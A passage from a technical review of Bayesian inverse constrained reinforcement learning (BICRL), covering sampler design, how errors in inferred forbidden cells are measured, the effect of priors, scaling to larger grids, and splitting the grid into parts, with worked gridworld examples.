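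With K copies, each iteration takes K solves, which can run in parallel. Exchanges need no extra solves if each copy stores its likelihood. Liang, Jia and Zhou (2025), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Discrete Sampling via Parallel Tempering*, recommend choosing temperatures that make all neighbouring exchanges equally likely to succeed. The best number of copies depends on Λ, the sum of the rejection rates between neighbours, which stays roughly constant however the temperatures are spaced. If Λ = 2, their formula gives about four copies. The formula relies on a simplifying assumption about how quickly each copy moves, so its result is a starting point.

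Tempering isn't always worthwhile. In *Adaptive Importance Tempering*, Valencia-Sanchez, Rosenthal and colleagues (2026) combined it with informed proposals and tested the method on artificial distributions with several peaks. It did better than plain Metropolis sampling with 3,000 binary variables but worse in low dimensions. They found that a straightforward combination increases the computation for every exchange by a factor proportional to the number of variables, and they designed an adaptive version that avoids this.

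### Locally informed proposals

A plain flip picks a cell blindly. Zanella instead scores every neighbouring set y of the current set x and proposes it with probability proportional to g(π(y)/π(x)), where

g(t) = t · g(1/t)

The functions √t and t/(1 + t), for example, have this property. The obvious choice, g(t) = t, lacks it and favours probable sets too strongly, so the acceptance rule has to reject many proposals to correct the bias.

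In the three-route example with absolute prohibitions and nothing marked, flipping A multiplies the likelihood by 7.51, flipping C by 1.02 and flipping B by 0. With g(t) = √t, the sampler proposes A 73% of the time, C 27% of the time and B never. Computing these probabilities takes three planning solves.

In Zanella's tests on orderings of 500 items, informed proposals were 10 to 100 times as efficient as the alternatives when the distribution was rough. When it was nearly flat, blind proposals produced more accepted moves per second. Informed proposals have a greater advantage in those tests than they would on a grid, because swapping two items changes only two factors of the probability, while flipping a cell can change action values across the grid.

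An exact informed proposal takes about n solves to make one useful move, while plain flips take 1 divided by their acceptance rate. As a rough rule, unless informed moves are much better directed, they reduce the number of solves only when plain flips are accepted less than about once in n attempts. On a 900-cell grid, that means an acceptance rate below about 0.11%. In the ten-cell gap with a flat prior, informed proposals with g(t) = √t would cut the search from 107,000 iterations to about 20,000, but would need about 18 million solves instead of 107,000.

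Parallel computing changes this comparison because a program can score all the neighbours at the same time, as *Bayesian Posterior Learning of Mixed Graphical Models* (2026) points out. With 900 processors, an iteration takes little longer than one solve. Zanella also suggests scoring only a random subset of the neighbours. With a subset of 30 cells, an iteration would take up to about 60 solves, half for the current set and half for the proposed one.

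Recent methods are designed to get more from each round of scoring. The original informed proposal flips only one indicator at a time because larger neighbourhoods take too much computation, as *Optimal Scaling for Locally Balanced Proposals in Discrete Spaces* (2022) explains. *Solving Integer Linear Programming with Parallel Tempering* (2026) combines tempering with a version that updates several variables per proposal. In *Hamiltonian dynamics for sampling on discrete spaces*, Barboni, Grazzi and Zanella (2026) add momentum, so the chain tends to continue in the same direction instead of undoing its recent moves. This could help with the slow drift in the total number of forbidden cells. The exact version never rejects a move, but it needs the probability of every neighbour at each step, so it would also take about n solves per step. They also offer approximations that need less computation,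 some based on gradients.

### When gradients mislead

Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, tested gradient-guided flips like those suggested earlier for BICRL. In their implementation, each step took about twice as long as a single-variable Gibbs update, but the method gave clearly larger effective sample sizes than other general-purpose samplers on a neural network trained on handwritten digits. They also proved that the gradient approximation keeps at least a fixed share of the exact proposal's efficiency if the gradient changes slowly enough. For a weakly connected Ising grid of any size, that share is 67%.

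With optimal action values, the gradient can change abruptly. The best policy crosses the ten-cell gap through one particular cell, and a gradient that holds this policy fixed treats closing that cell as if it closed the whole gap. For three trips along the detour, it predicts the log-likelihood will rise by about 29. The real change is zero, because the demonstrator could use the next cell. On a 900-cell grid, the sampler would propose this flip more than 99.9% of the time and accept it about once in 2.5 million attempts. The samples would still be correct in the long run, but the chain would be far slower than with plain flips.

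Soft action values reduce this problem by spreading the estimated effect over all ten cells. The sampler would then accept roughly three in ten of the flips that close the first cell. If the sampler uses optimal values instead, it would be safer to cap the estimates and make most proposals plain flips. Either version would need testing against exact enumeration on a map with a wide gap before anyone relied on it.

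## How accurately has sampling recovered forbidden states in experiments?

BICRL inferred constraints more accurately than previous methods in tests by Papadimitriou and colleagues. They also say it can learn from imperfect demonstrators and in environments with random outcomes.

Whether one method is more accurate than another depends on what counts as an error. A greedy method returns a list of cells it marks as forbidden, so an experimenter can count the free cells it includes and the forbidden cells it misses. A sampler returns the probability that each cell is forbidden, so its score also depends on the prior and on the rule that turns probabilities into a list. Error counts for a greedy method on a small grid are a useful baseline.

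### Error counts on a 36-cell grid

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, tested MOCI, a greedy method that learns what the demonstrators like as well as which states are forbidden to them. The demonstrators cross a 6-by-6 grid from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, and water cells are forbidden to all of them. Ten trajectories come from a demonstrator who likes grass and ten from one who likes rocks. MOCI receives all 20 shuffled together, without labels.

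In each iteration, MOCI estimates which type of walker produced each trajectory and what each type prefers, then adds forbidden cells with a greedy search like Scobee and Sastry's. The threshold for adding a cell here is a gain of 0.05 in average log-likelihood per trajectory.

The table gives averages and standard deviations over 50 runs with different demonstrations. One version of MOCI assumed a single type of walker, and the other assumed two. The last two rows are totals calculated from the reported rates, which are consistent with a grid of 36 cells, exactly four of them forbidden.

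| Measure | One type assumed | Two types assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Marked cells that are truly forbidden | 85.7% ± 17.6 | 86.9% ± 15.7 |
| Forbidden cells found | 93.5% ± 14.1 | 95.5% ± 10.9 |
| Free cells wrongly marked | 2.2% ± 2.7 | 2.1% ± 2.6 |
| Mean squared error per cell | 0.027 ± 0.038 | 0.023 ± 0.032 |
| False alarms in 50 runs | 35 | 33 |
| Missed cells in 50 runs | 13 | 9 |

Most runs found all four forbidden cells, and false alarms were more common than misses. Only 2% of free cells were marked as forbidden, but because free cells outnumbered forbidden ones eight to one, these false alarms made up 33 of the 224 marked cells, or about one in seven.

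Scobee and Sastry define the false positive rate as the share of selected constraints that are false. Shah and colleagues' figures are consistent with a different definition, the share of free cells that the method marks as forbidden. Over these 50 runs, the first definition gives 15% and the second gives 2%, so the rates in the two papers are not comparable.

Shah and colleagues also compared MOCI with two earlier methods on a 5-by-5 grid. MOCI's mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for the greedy method of *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* and 0.36 for the neural-network method of *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. On the 6-by-6 grid, a learner that marked no states as forbidden would have an error of 4/36, or 0.11. If a similar share of the 5-by-5 grid was forbidden, such a learner would have had a lower error than both earlier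 methods.

A wrong nominal reward is a likely cause. The older greedy method takes the reward as given, and no single reward describes both a walker who seeks out grass and one who seeks out rocks. Mixing two types of walker is probably not the main problem, since MOCI did nearly as well on the larger grid when it assumed only one type but still learned its reward from the demonstrations. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the harm from a wrong reward than of which method searches better for forbidden cells. BICRL also takes the reward as given, so it could have the same weakness.

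BICRL was not among the baselines. None of the three methods samples sets of forbidden states, though MOCI does compute the probability that each type of walker produced a given trajectory.

### Why free cells end up on the list

Several of MOCI's false constraints were in cells that neither walker had visited, including an ordinary cell at the top right. Shah and colleagues attribute these errors to limited coverage. The effect of limited coverage is easy to calculate when there is only one type of walker and only one cell is in doubt.

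If a share p of trips would cross the cell when it is free, forbidding it raises the log-likelihood of each trip that avoids it by −log(1 − p). The next table applies this to 20 trips. Its last column is the posterior probability that the cell is forbidden if none of the trips enters it, given a prior of 4 in 36.

| Trips expected to cross the cell | Chance that all 20 miss it by luck | Gain per trip | Marked at threshold 0.05? | Posterior probability |
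|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 0.010 | no | 13% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.051 | yes | 26% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.105 | yes | 51% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 0.223 | yes | 92% |

The greedy method marks the cell in the second row, which has only a 26% chance of being forbidden, the same way it marks the cell in the last row, which has a 92% chance. A converged sampler would give both probabilities. This is the clearest advantage a posterior should have over a list on such a grid, and a direct comparison between MOCI and BICRL could measure it.

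A higher threshold removes these false alarms. Shah and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 2, and the highest gave the fewest. At a threshold of 2, the method marks a cell as forbidden only if forbidding it would rule out more than 86% of expected trips. Twenty trips would almost never all miss a free cell that popular, but the method would also overlook most real prohibitions. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and call the choice of threshold arguably the most critical step in using MOCI.

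The false-alarm rate was higher with only one demonstration and fell as more were added. With 20 demonstrations, it rose slightly as the grid grew from 5 by 5 to 10 by 10. A larger grid also has more free cells, so the same rate produces more false alarms. A rate of 2% is about half a cell on the smaller grid and about two cells on the larger one.

### How should one score a probability?

A sampler can score badly even when its probabilities correctly reflect the evidence. Suppose that in the same 36-cell grid, the demonstrations establish that 14 cells are free, give each of the four forbidden cells a 0.95 marginal probability of being forbidden, and contain no information about the other 18 cells, which are also free. Under a flat prior, those 18 cells stay at 0.5. The mean squared error is then 0.125, which is five times MOCI's and slightly worse than marking no cells as forbidden.

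The problem is more obvious when the marginals are turned into a list of forbidden cells. If the rule is to list every cell above 50%, sampling noise determines which of the 18 uninformed cells are listed. About nine of them are, which gives a false-alarm rate of 28%.

With a 5% prior, the uninformed cells stay at 5%. Even if this prior also pulled the four forbidden cells down to 0.8, the mean squared error would be only 0.006. The demonstrations and the sampler are the same in both cases, so the prior can determine whether BICRL or a greedy method does better. The greedy method has a built-in bias toward small sets because it starts with nothing forbidden and adds a cell only when there is a reason to.

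Calibration is a better test of a posterior. The experimenter draws many maps from the prior, generates demonstrations on each, runs the sampler and collects the cells whose marginal probability of being forbidden is near 30%. About 30% of those cells should actually be forbidden. This tests the program and the chain together, but it assumes that the prior and the model of the demonstrator are both right.

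### Fragments, mistakes and random moves

BICRL's likelihood has one factor per recorded state-action pair, so cutting 200 recorded moves into fragments and shuffling them leaves the likelihood unchanged. An experiment that does only this cannot reveal a loss of accuracy. Accuracy depends on which moves are missing. In the three-route example, all the evidence about A and C comes from the choice at the start. If the recording begins halfway along route B, it shows only that B is open, and A and C both stay at 50%. A demanding test would therefore remove the moves at junctions.

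Tests with imperfect demonstrators are also hard to interpret because the learner may be given information that isn't available for real demonstrators. If the experimenter generates the mistakes from a softmax and the learner assumes the same softmax, with the same reliability β, the exact rate of mistakes is built into the learner.

In the three-route example, suppose nothing is forbidden and the demonstrator is rather careless, with β = 0.5. They take route B on 24% of trips even though A is better. After one such trip, a learner that assumes β = 2 assigns a 98% probability to A being forbidden. With the correct β, the probability would be 77% under the flat prior. Repeated trips would soon correct the mistake, because a careless demonstrator would take A before long. On a large grid, though, the demonstrations may pass many junctions only once or twice.

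Most of the experiments are weakened by generating trajectories from a model that matches the one used to interpret them. For example, Shah and colleagues generated theirs with soft value iteration, which matches the maximum-entropy model that MOCI uses. Scobee and Sastry's walking experiment is an exception because its trajectories came from human volunteers.

*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) tests a method that learns a single set of finite penalties, rather than sampling many, in environments with random outcomes. It adapts the usual error counts to probabilities, so a false positive is an unconstrained item to which the learner assigns too high a probability. Both false positives and missed constraints fell strongly as the number of demonstrations grew, so a learner can recover soft constraints despite random moves and without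 a posterior.

How experimenters prepare the data can also affect the results. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* trains expert agents that know the true constraints and normally discards every trajectory in which they break one. When outcomes are random, this filter makes the experts look more careful than they are. If an expert chooses a risky route on half of its trips and enters a forbidden state on a fifth of those, the risky route makes up only 44% of the remaining trips. The benchmark can also keep the violating trajectories, which better tests a method with finite penalties.

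### Choosing the next demonstration

In active learning, the learner uses the posterior to request the demonstration that it expects to be most informative.

In the three-route example with absolute prohibitions, C has a marginal of 0.53 after one trip along B, and the expected squared error of that marginal is 0.249. Suppose the learner can either watch another trip from the same start or ask the demonstrator to begin at a different junction, where the route through C is worth −2 and the only alternative is worth −6 and known to be open. Another trip from the original start would reduce the expected squared error to 0.234, and one from the new junction would reduce it to 0.008. A demonstrator who is free to use C almost always does so from the new junction, so a single trip from there shows with near certainty whether C is forbidden.

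This advantage comes mostly from the new starting point, and any varied set of starting points might provide it. Comparing active requests only with repeated trips from one place could therefore overstate how much the posterior helps. A fairer comparison would also include random starts and a simple rule such as "start next to the cells that nobody has visited". The posterior is worth the computing time if active requests need clearly fewer demonstrations than these alternatives.

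"Confidence-Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning" describes a related method that takes a desired confidence level and returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as restrictive as the true one. If the resulting policy doesn't perform well enough, the user can collect more demonstrations. BICRL's samples could support a similar rule for when to stop, if the chain has mixed.

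### Planning cautiously

Robust planning uses the posterior to avoid policies that would do badly if an unlikely set of constraints were true. Suppose a shortcut passes through the cell from the earlier example, which has a 5% chance of being forbidden and a penalty of −10, and saves three steps, each with a reward of −1. A planner that maximises the average return takes the shortcut, and one that relies on the most probable set of constraints usually does too.

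A more cautious planner could average the penalty over only the worst tenth of the samples. For the shortcut, the cell is forbidden in half of those samples, so the average penalty is 5 and the planner takes the longer route. Over 20 maps like this one, it would take 60 extra steps and avoid one violation on average.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a violation is, so researchers should report both violations and rewards. Reporting only violations would favour whichever planner avoided the most cells. The comparison also needs many maps, because the more cautious planner looks worse on 19 out of 20.

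### Safe policies from incomplete sets

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* evaluates a learned constraint by the policy it produces. It measures how often the policy breaks the true constraint and how much reward the agent collects before the first violation. The second measure prevents a method from scoring well by forbidding nearly everything. The benchmark includes gridworlds mainly to show the recovered constraints on a map.

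A learner can do well on both measures even if it infers the wrong forbidden set. In the earlier example, route A runs through two suspect cells, A1 and A2. If both are forbidden, a learner that marks only A1 still avoids the route, so its policy is as safe and as fast as one based on the full set. The missing cell would matter only in a task where the agent entered the route from the other end.

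*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found the same thing in practice. It tested six exploration strategies for learning constraints on four gridworlds, including random exploration. In two of the gridworlds, the learners recovered only part of the true constraint. According to the paper, this is because its method looks for the smallest set of constraints that explains the expert's behaviour, and the agent would earn no more reward by entering the unidentified part.

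Those missed cells count as errors if the experimenter compares the list with the true map, even though the demonstrations may contain no evidence about them. A sampler has no built-in preference for the smallest set, so cells without evidence keep their prior probability of being forbidden. A planner on a new task could then distinguish them from cells that the demonstrators safely crossed, which a list of forbidden cells doesn't allow. An experiment would need a second task that passes through the unexplored part of the map to measure this.

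The benchmark also includes a method that learns an approximate posterior. It gives each state-action pair a separate Beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1, for how permissible the action is. These distributions can represent doubt about A1 and about A2 but, unlike BICRL's samples, cannot represent that at least one of them must be forbidden. Violation rates on the original task might not differ as a result.

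The benchmark is based on the idea that it is reasonable to infer a place is unsafe if no expert ever visits it. The unvisited cells on Shah and colleagues' grid show that this inference works only for places the experts would have visited if they had been allowed to.

### Forbidden cells and doomed cells

Even unlimited demonstrations may not identify the forbidden states themselves. Qadri and colleagues give the example of a driver crossing a forest. The real constraint is to avoid hitting a tree, but a careful driver also avoids every combination of position and speed that makes a crash inevitable. Together with the crashes, these states form the backward reachable tube.

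Their argument compares two drivers, one who must avoid hitting trees and one who must avoid the whole tube. Any policy that never hits a tree also stays out of the tube, since entering it leads to a crash, and any policy that avoids the tube avoids the trees inside it. The two drivers therefore have the same safe policies and the same best ones, so their demonstrations cannot show which rule they are following.

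Qadri and colleagues then prove that an idealised learner recovers the tube. The learner first computes how an unconstrained driver would behave, then finds the cost function that best separates the states this driver visits from those the expert visits. The proof assumes that the learner knows the expert's true distribution over states. With 20 trajectories, the expert would miss some states only by chance, so the learned set would be larger than the tube.

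The tube depends on the vehicle. Suppose a car moves along a row of cells, and the driver can reduce its speed by one cell per step before each move. From a speed of four, the car travels 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 more cells before it stops, so it will hit a wall that is six or fewer cells ahead. A car whose brakes reduce its speed by two cells per step would stop after only two cells. A constraint learned from the first car would be too cautious for the second, and one learned from the second would let the first crash.

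In BICRL, this would be another case of ambiguity between cells. If a one-way passage is a single cell that leads only to a forbidden cell, the two would be as hard to tell apart as A1 and A2, and each would have a marginal of about two thirds. An experimenter comparing the result with the true map would count the passage cell as a false alarm, although a planner that moves the same way should avoid it.

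Ordinary gridworlds rarely expose this problem. In most of them, the walker can turn around in any cell, and in Shah and colleagues' grid it can also stay where it is. If moves are deterministic, a walker in a free cell can therefore always avoid the forbidden ones, so the forbidden set and the tube are identical. A learner could score perfectly on all such maps and still recover the wrong set for a car. Adding speed to the state would be a simple test, but it would increase the number of indicators, since a 36-cell grid with five possible speeds has 180 states.

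## What happens to the posterior as the number of states grows?

BICRL's posterior becomes less useful as the grid grows, for two reasons. The chain proposes fewer flips per cell, which more computing can fix. But the demonstrations also cover a smaller share of the grid, and even an exact posterior would leave the uncovered cells near their prior.

### A fixed number of flips

With 20,000 flips, the chain proposes each cell about 312 times on an 8-by-8 grid and about 12 times on a 40-by-40 grid.

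The effect on the marginals follows from the variance of their estimates, which is p(1 − p)/m for a marginal p estimated from m independent draws, and so at most 1/(4m). For a chain, m is the effective sample size. *Inferences in Bayesian variable selection problems with large model spaces* (García-Donato and Martínez-Beneito, 2011) gives this formula for choosing variables in a regression, a problem that also has one yes-or-no indicator per item and too many combinations to list.

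If the demonstrations contain no information about a cell and the prior is flat, the chain accepts every flip proposed there. On a grid of n cells, the indicator then changes with probability 1/n in each iteration, so the correlation ρ between its successive values is 1 − 2/n. Over K iterations, the effective sample size is

m = K (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ) = K / (n − 1)

This is almost exactly the number of times the chain proposes the cell. The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 0.5/√m for such a cell.

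| Grid | Proposals per cell | Standard error of a 50% marginal | Flips needed for a standard error of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 | 312 | 0.028 | 18,000 |
| 16 by 16 | 78 | 0.057 | 71,000 |
| 40 by 40 | 12 | 0.14 | 444,000 |

The number of flips must grow in proportion to the number of cells to keep the same precision, and each flip needs a planning solve, which also takes longer on a larger grid. The figures apply to independent cells, and cells that jointly block a route can need far more flips.

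The chain is more likely to miss cells with a small probability of being forbidden when the grid is large, which matters for safety. If a cell has a 5% marginal probability of being forbidden, there is about a 49% chance that the chain never marks it on the 40-by-40 grid, making the estimate exactly zero. This almost never happens on the 8-by-8 grid.

Averages over the whole grid remain much more accurate. If every cell is uninformed, the estimated share of forbidden cells has a standard error of 0.0035 on both grids, because the error depends on the total number of flips, not the number per cell. A user who checks only this share could conclude that the chain has run long enough while the estimates for individual cells are still mostly noise.

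Precision falls faster as the number of states grows if computing time is fixed instead of the number of flips, because planning also takes longer. At the speeds that *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports for PolicyWalk, an hour yields about 400 effective samples with 36 states but only 15 with 144. The standard error of a probability near 50% would rise from 0.025 to 0.13.

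### How much of the grid a demonstration covers

A trip across an n-by-n grid visits roughly n of its n² cells, or about 12% of an 8-by-8 grid and 2.5% of a 40-by-40 grid.

The demonstrator also provides evidence about cells that it could have entered but didn't. Suppose it walks the length of a middle row to a goal at the far end. It can move in four directions, each step has a reward of −1, β = 1, there is no discounting and prohibitions are absolute. Under a flat prior, the exact posterior has three parts:

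- The cells in the row are free, because the demonstrator walked through them.
- A typical cell directly above or below the row has a marginal of 53%. Stepping into it and back would waste two steps, so the demonstrator would probably have stayed out anyway. Ten identical trips raise the marginal to 75%.
- Every other cell stays at exactly 50%, like the bottom row of the earlier map, because an equally good route always avoids it.

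Repeating the trip never changes the last group, which contains 40 of the 64 cells on the smaller grid and 1,480 of the 1,600 on the larger one. It would take at least three such trips to put every cell within one row of a trip on the smaller grid, and at least 14 on the larger one. Real demonstrations often share a start and a goal, so they overlap and cover fewer cells than well-spaced trips would.

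The reward of an unvisited cell can still be well identified if the cell blocks an attractive route. In the 3-by-3 test of *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the unsafe cell lies directly between the start and the goal, and the 50 recorded steps never enter it. ValueWalk inferred a strongly negative reward there because it takes into account where each move leads. AVRIL, which doesn't, gave the unsafe cell about the same reward as most other cells.

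Even on those nine cells, the data left the goal's reward ambiguous. The demonstrator might have headed for the goal because the goal itself was rewarding, or because reaching it ended a walk through cells with negative rewards. ValueWalk's samples included both explanations, and running the chain longer would not have ruled out either.

### Which error is larger?

If the prior and the model of the demonstrator are right, the expected squared error of an estimated marginal is

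p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)/m

The first term is the uncertainty that remains in the exact posterior, and the second is the sampling error. The next table applies the formula to one trip along the middle row, averaged over all cells.

| Grid | Cells left at the prior | Squared error, exact posterior | Squared error after 20,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 | 62% | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| 16 by 16 | 81% | 0.234 | 0.237 |
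| 40 by 40 | 92% | 0.244 | 0.263 |

On the largest grid, running the chain forever would reduce the error by only about 7%. More varied demonstrations could reduce it much further. The comparison would favour the sampler less if the chain had missed an important set, such as one that closes a wide gap.

The prior therefore determines the marginals for most of the map. Suppose a planner avoids every cell with a marginal above 10%. Under a flat prior, it would avoid all 1,480 uncovered cells on the 40-by-40 grid. Under a 5% prior, it could enter all of them if it had the exact marginals, although the demonstrations don't support either choice.

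### Why the most probable set fails first

Suppose 50 cells are undecided, each with an independent 40% probability of being forbidden. The MAP estimate marks none of them as forbidden, since each is more likely to be free. But on average 20 of the 50 are forbidden, so the most probable set of forbidden cells is not a typical one.

With fifty undecided cells, the MAP set has probability 0.6⁵⁰, or about 8 in a trillion. With five it would be 7.8%, and with ten, 0.6%. Each extra cell multiplies this probability by 0.6 but doesn't change the other cells' marginals. A thousand independent draws estimate each marginal with a standard error of 0.015, but the MAP set would appear on average only once in about 120 billion draws.

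In practice, a program reports the best-scoring set it has sampled. Among a thousand independent draws, that set would typically mark about nine of the 50 cells. A second run would also mark about nine, but only one or two would be the same as in the first. A search that accepts only improvements would easily find the true MAP set in this example, but that set would still not be representative of the posterior. On a grid with gaps, such a search could get stuck.

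García-Donato and Martínez-Beneito argue for estimating the posterior from visit counts rather than weighting each distinct sampled set by its likelihood, which the program also stores. Visit counts give unbiased estimates even if the chain never visits a set twice, while weighting gives every unvisited set a probability of zero. The two researchers compared both methods with the exact answer for a regression with 35 candidate variables, or 34 billion combinations, and found that visit counts were generally more accurate.

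In the 50-cell example, the bias arises because the more probable sets already appear more often in the sample, so weighting them by their probability counts that probability twice. The estimated marginals would be about 31% instead of 40%, and drawing more samples would not help until the sample covered much of the space.

Other work on regression supports relying on marginals. *A Metropolized adaptive subspace algorithm for high-dimensional Bayesian variable selection* (2021) reports stable marginals with tens of thousands of candidate variables, but notes that estimates for individual combinations are typically unreliable. A large number of indicators is therefore not a barrier in itself. Regression is easier, though, because scoring a combination requires no planning solve.

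*Measuring Global Credibility with Application to Local Sequence Alignment* uses a credibility limit to describe how far a single estimate may be from the truth. The limit is the smallest number of differences from the estimate within which a chosen share of the posterior lies. In the 50-cell example, the 95% limit around the MAP set is 26 cells. A program can estimate this limit by counting the cells that differ between the reported set and each sample, then taking the 95th percentile. This works even if the chain never visits the same set twice.

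### Turning marginals into a list

The usual way to turn marginals into a set of forbidden states is to include every cell whose marginal probability of being forbidden is at least 50%. Barbieri and Berger (2004), in *Optimal predictive model selection*, call this the median probability model. They note that comparing k frequencies with one half is often much easier than estimating how often a chain visits each of 2ᵏ combinations. They also prove that, under fairly strict conditions, the median probability model is the best single model for prediction in linear regression. That theorem doesn't carry over to forbidden states, where the aim is to plan a safe route.

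A simpler justification does carry over. *Generalized Centroid Estimators in Bioinformatics* contrasts the single most likely solution, which maximises the chance of being exactly right, with an estimator that minimises the expected number of wrong entries. When any combination of forbidden cells is possible, marking each cell whose posterior probability of being forbidden is above 50% minimises the expected number of misclassified cells.

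Barbieri and Berger note that the two estimates agree when the indicators are independent, so in the 50-cell example the threshold also marks no cells. The expected number of errors is 20, all of them forbidden cells left off the list. No other list has a lower expected number, but the result is poor if missing a forbidden cell is worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold should be 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, and the list would include all 50 cells.

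Thresholding also magnifies sampling error. With 20,000 flips on a 40-by-40 grid, about a quarter of the cells with a true marginal of 40% would have estimates above 50%, so the list would contain about a dozen of the 50 cells, chosen by chance. On an 8-by-8 grid, the list would almost always be empty, as it should be.

As in the earlier example of a closed route with three suspect cells, the list can also leave out every cell that might be blocking a route. Dividing the same space into smaller cells makes this worse. Suppose the demonstrations make it certain that something blocks a corridor, but contain no evidence about where. If each cell has a 5% prior probability of being forbidden and the corridor has k cells, each cell's marginal is

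0.05 / (1 − 0.95ᵏ)

With two cells, both marginals are 51%, so the list includes both cells. With three cells, the marginals are 35%, so the list includes none. With 20 cells, the marginals are 8%, barely above the 5% for a cell without evidence. Even a planner that avoids every cell above 10% would then use a corridor that is certainly blocked.

*The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) describes a similar effect in regression when a variable has many near-copies. It discusses dilution priors, which assign a probability to the whole group of copies and divide it among them. On a grid, the user could set a prior probability that the corridor is blocked and keep it fixed as the cells become smaller. With an independent 5% prior on each cell, the probability of a blocked corridor before any demonstrations would rise from 10% with two cells to 64% with 20. A dilution prior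 prevents this increase but spreads the group's probability over the same number of cells, so the planner still needs to check whole routes in the samples.

### How many observations are enough?

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, first posted in 2024, bounds how much data constraint inference needs in a tabular environment. The learner knows the reward but not the transition probabilities or the expert's policy. As it explores, each sample shows where an action taken in a state led and which action the expert would take in that same state.

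One of the paper's two algorithms, BEAR, sends the agent where it can most reduce a bound on the remaining error. With S states and A actions, the number of samples it needs is at most of the order of

σ² S A / ((1 − γ)² ε²)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here ε is the permitted error, and σ grows as the rewards become larger relative to the smallest nonzero difference in value between an action and the expert's choice. The other algorithm, PCSE, considers only policies that could still be optimal. It has the same worst-case bound and a tighter one on some problems, and it needed the fewest samples in the experiments.

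If nothing else changes, going from an 8-by-8 to a 40-by-40 grid multiplies the bound by 25, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by four. The discount factor can matter more, because σ also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 multiplies the bound by about 70. A larger grid is a reason to raise γ, because at γ = 0.9 a reward 40 steps away keeps only 1.5% of its value. These are upper bounds, so the actual number of samples may grow more slowly.

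The guarantee covers the set of feasible cost functions, which make the expert's policy optimal while forbidding no more than is needed to explain it. With high probability, each feasible cost function has a close match in the learner's set, and vice versa. Two cost functions are close if their expected total costs under optimal policies differ by at most ε. The guarantee doesn't identify which feasible cost function is the true one.

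The bound concerns exploration, not how long a Markov chain must run. Its samples are new observations, while BICRL's iterations only process existing ones. BICRL is given the transition probabilities, so it needs no samples to learn them. However, it has the expert's choices only along the demonstrated routes, whereas the exploring learner gets them in every state it reaches, so the bound leaves out much of the difficulty of obtaining the expert's choices in enough states.

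Even so, in the paper's four gridworlds, where actions had a 5% chance of failing, the learners recovered only part of the true constraint on two maps. There, the overlap between learned and true constraints levelled off, while the learned policies approached the expert's reward and cost. This plateau suggests that the learners did not miss constraints simply because they had too few samples.

All four maps are 7 by 7, so the experiments don't test how the required number of samples grows with grid size. The gridworld in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is also 7 by 7, with four constraint maps. A single trip across a 7-by-7 grid visits about 14% of its cells, compared with 2.5% on a 40-by-40 grid, so good results on the smaller grid can hide most of the coverage problem.

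## Which changes let the method reach larger problems?

BICRL scales poorly to large grids because every cell adds an unknown and every proposal requires planning over the whole environment. Splitting the grid into parts makes each planning problem smaller. Assigning the indicators to features of the environment, such as terrain types, instead of individual cells leaves far fewer unknowns. If people can also rank demonstrations by quality, the sampler no longer has to plan.

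### Splitting the grid

Hierarchical BICRL, part of the 2022 journal version, infers constraints separately in sub-spaces of the environment, then combines the local results into a global estimate. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe the result as accurate and computationally efficient.

Splitting a grid into parts and running a separate chain in each saves time because each planning solve covers fewer cells. Suppose a user splits a 20-by-20 grid into four 10-by-10 parts. At 100 proposals per cell, the total is still 40,000 proposals, but each solve covers 100 cells instead of 400. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimates of computing time.

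| Planning method | Whole grid | Four parts in turn | Four parts in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, possible moves only | 4.6 minutes | 69 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Value iteration, full table | 3.8 hours | 14 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Policy iteration, standard elimination | 71 minutes | 67 seconds | 17 seconds |

Each part of the map needs its own planning task. The simplest choice is to set the goal at the cell where the demonstrator leaves that part. If the part is a room with one exit and there is no discounting, this gives the same probabilities as planning over the whole map. Every route to the real goal goes through that exit, so whatever happens beyond it adds the same amount to every option and cancels in the softmax. Splitting a map along its walls is therefore better than splitting it into equal squares.

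Splitting the grid loses information when the cells that explain a detour lie in different parts. In the earlier example, route A ran through two suspect cells, A1 and A2, and the demonstrator took route B. When the whole grid is used, each cell's marginal probability of being forbidden is 0.64, and the probability that at least one is forbidden is 96%. If the border between two parts runs between A1 and A2, and route B crosses it elsewhere, neither local task gives the demonstrator a reason to use route A, so both cells stay at 0.50. The probability that at least one is forbidden is then 75%, the same as before the demonstration.

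The local tasks could instead keep the real goal and assume that everything outside the part is open. The choice between the routes happens in A1's part, so the method attributes that choice entirely to A1. The marginal probability that A1 is forbidden rises to 0.89 after one trip and almost to 1 after ten, but the correct value is about two thirds. If A2 is actually the forbidden cell, the joined map marks A1 as forbidden with near certainty, although it is free, and leaves A2 at 50%.

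One repair would be to use the local chains only to suggest moves. A chain on the whole grid would propose replacing the pattern in one part with a sample from that part's local chain. With a flat prior and a fixed penalty, it would accept the new vector c′ in place of c with probability

min(1, L(c′) ℓ(c) / (L(c) ℓ(c′)))

where L is the likelihood on the whole grid and ℓ is the local one. Each proposal would take a full planning solve, but it could change up to 100 indicators at once. The samples would follow the correct posterior in the long run, although the chain would reject most proposals if the local and global likelihoods disagreed strongly.

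### One indicator for a whole terrain

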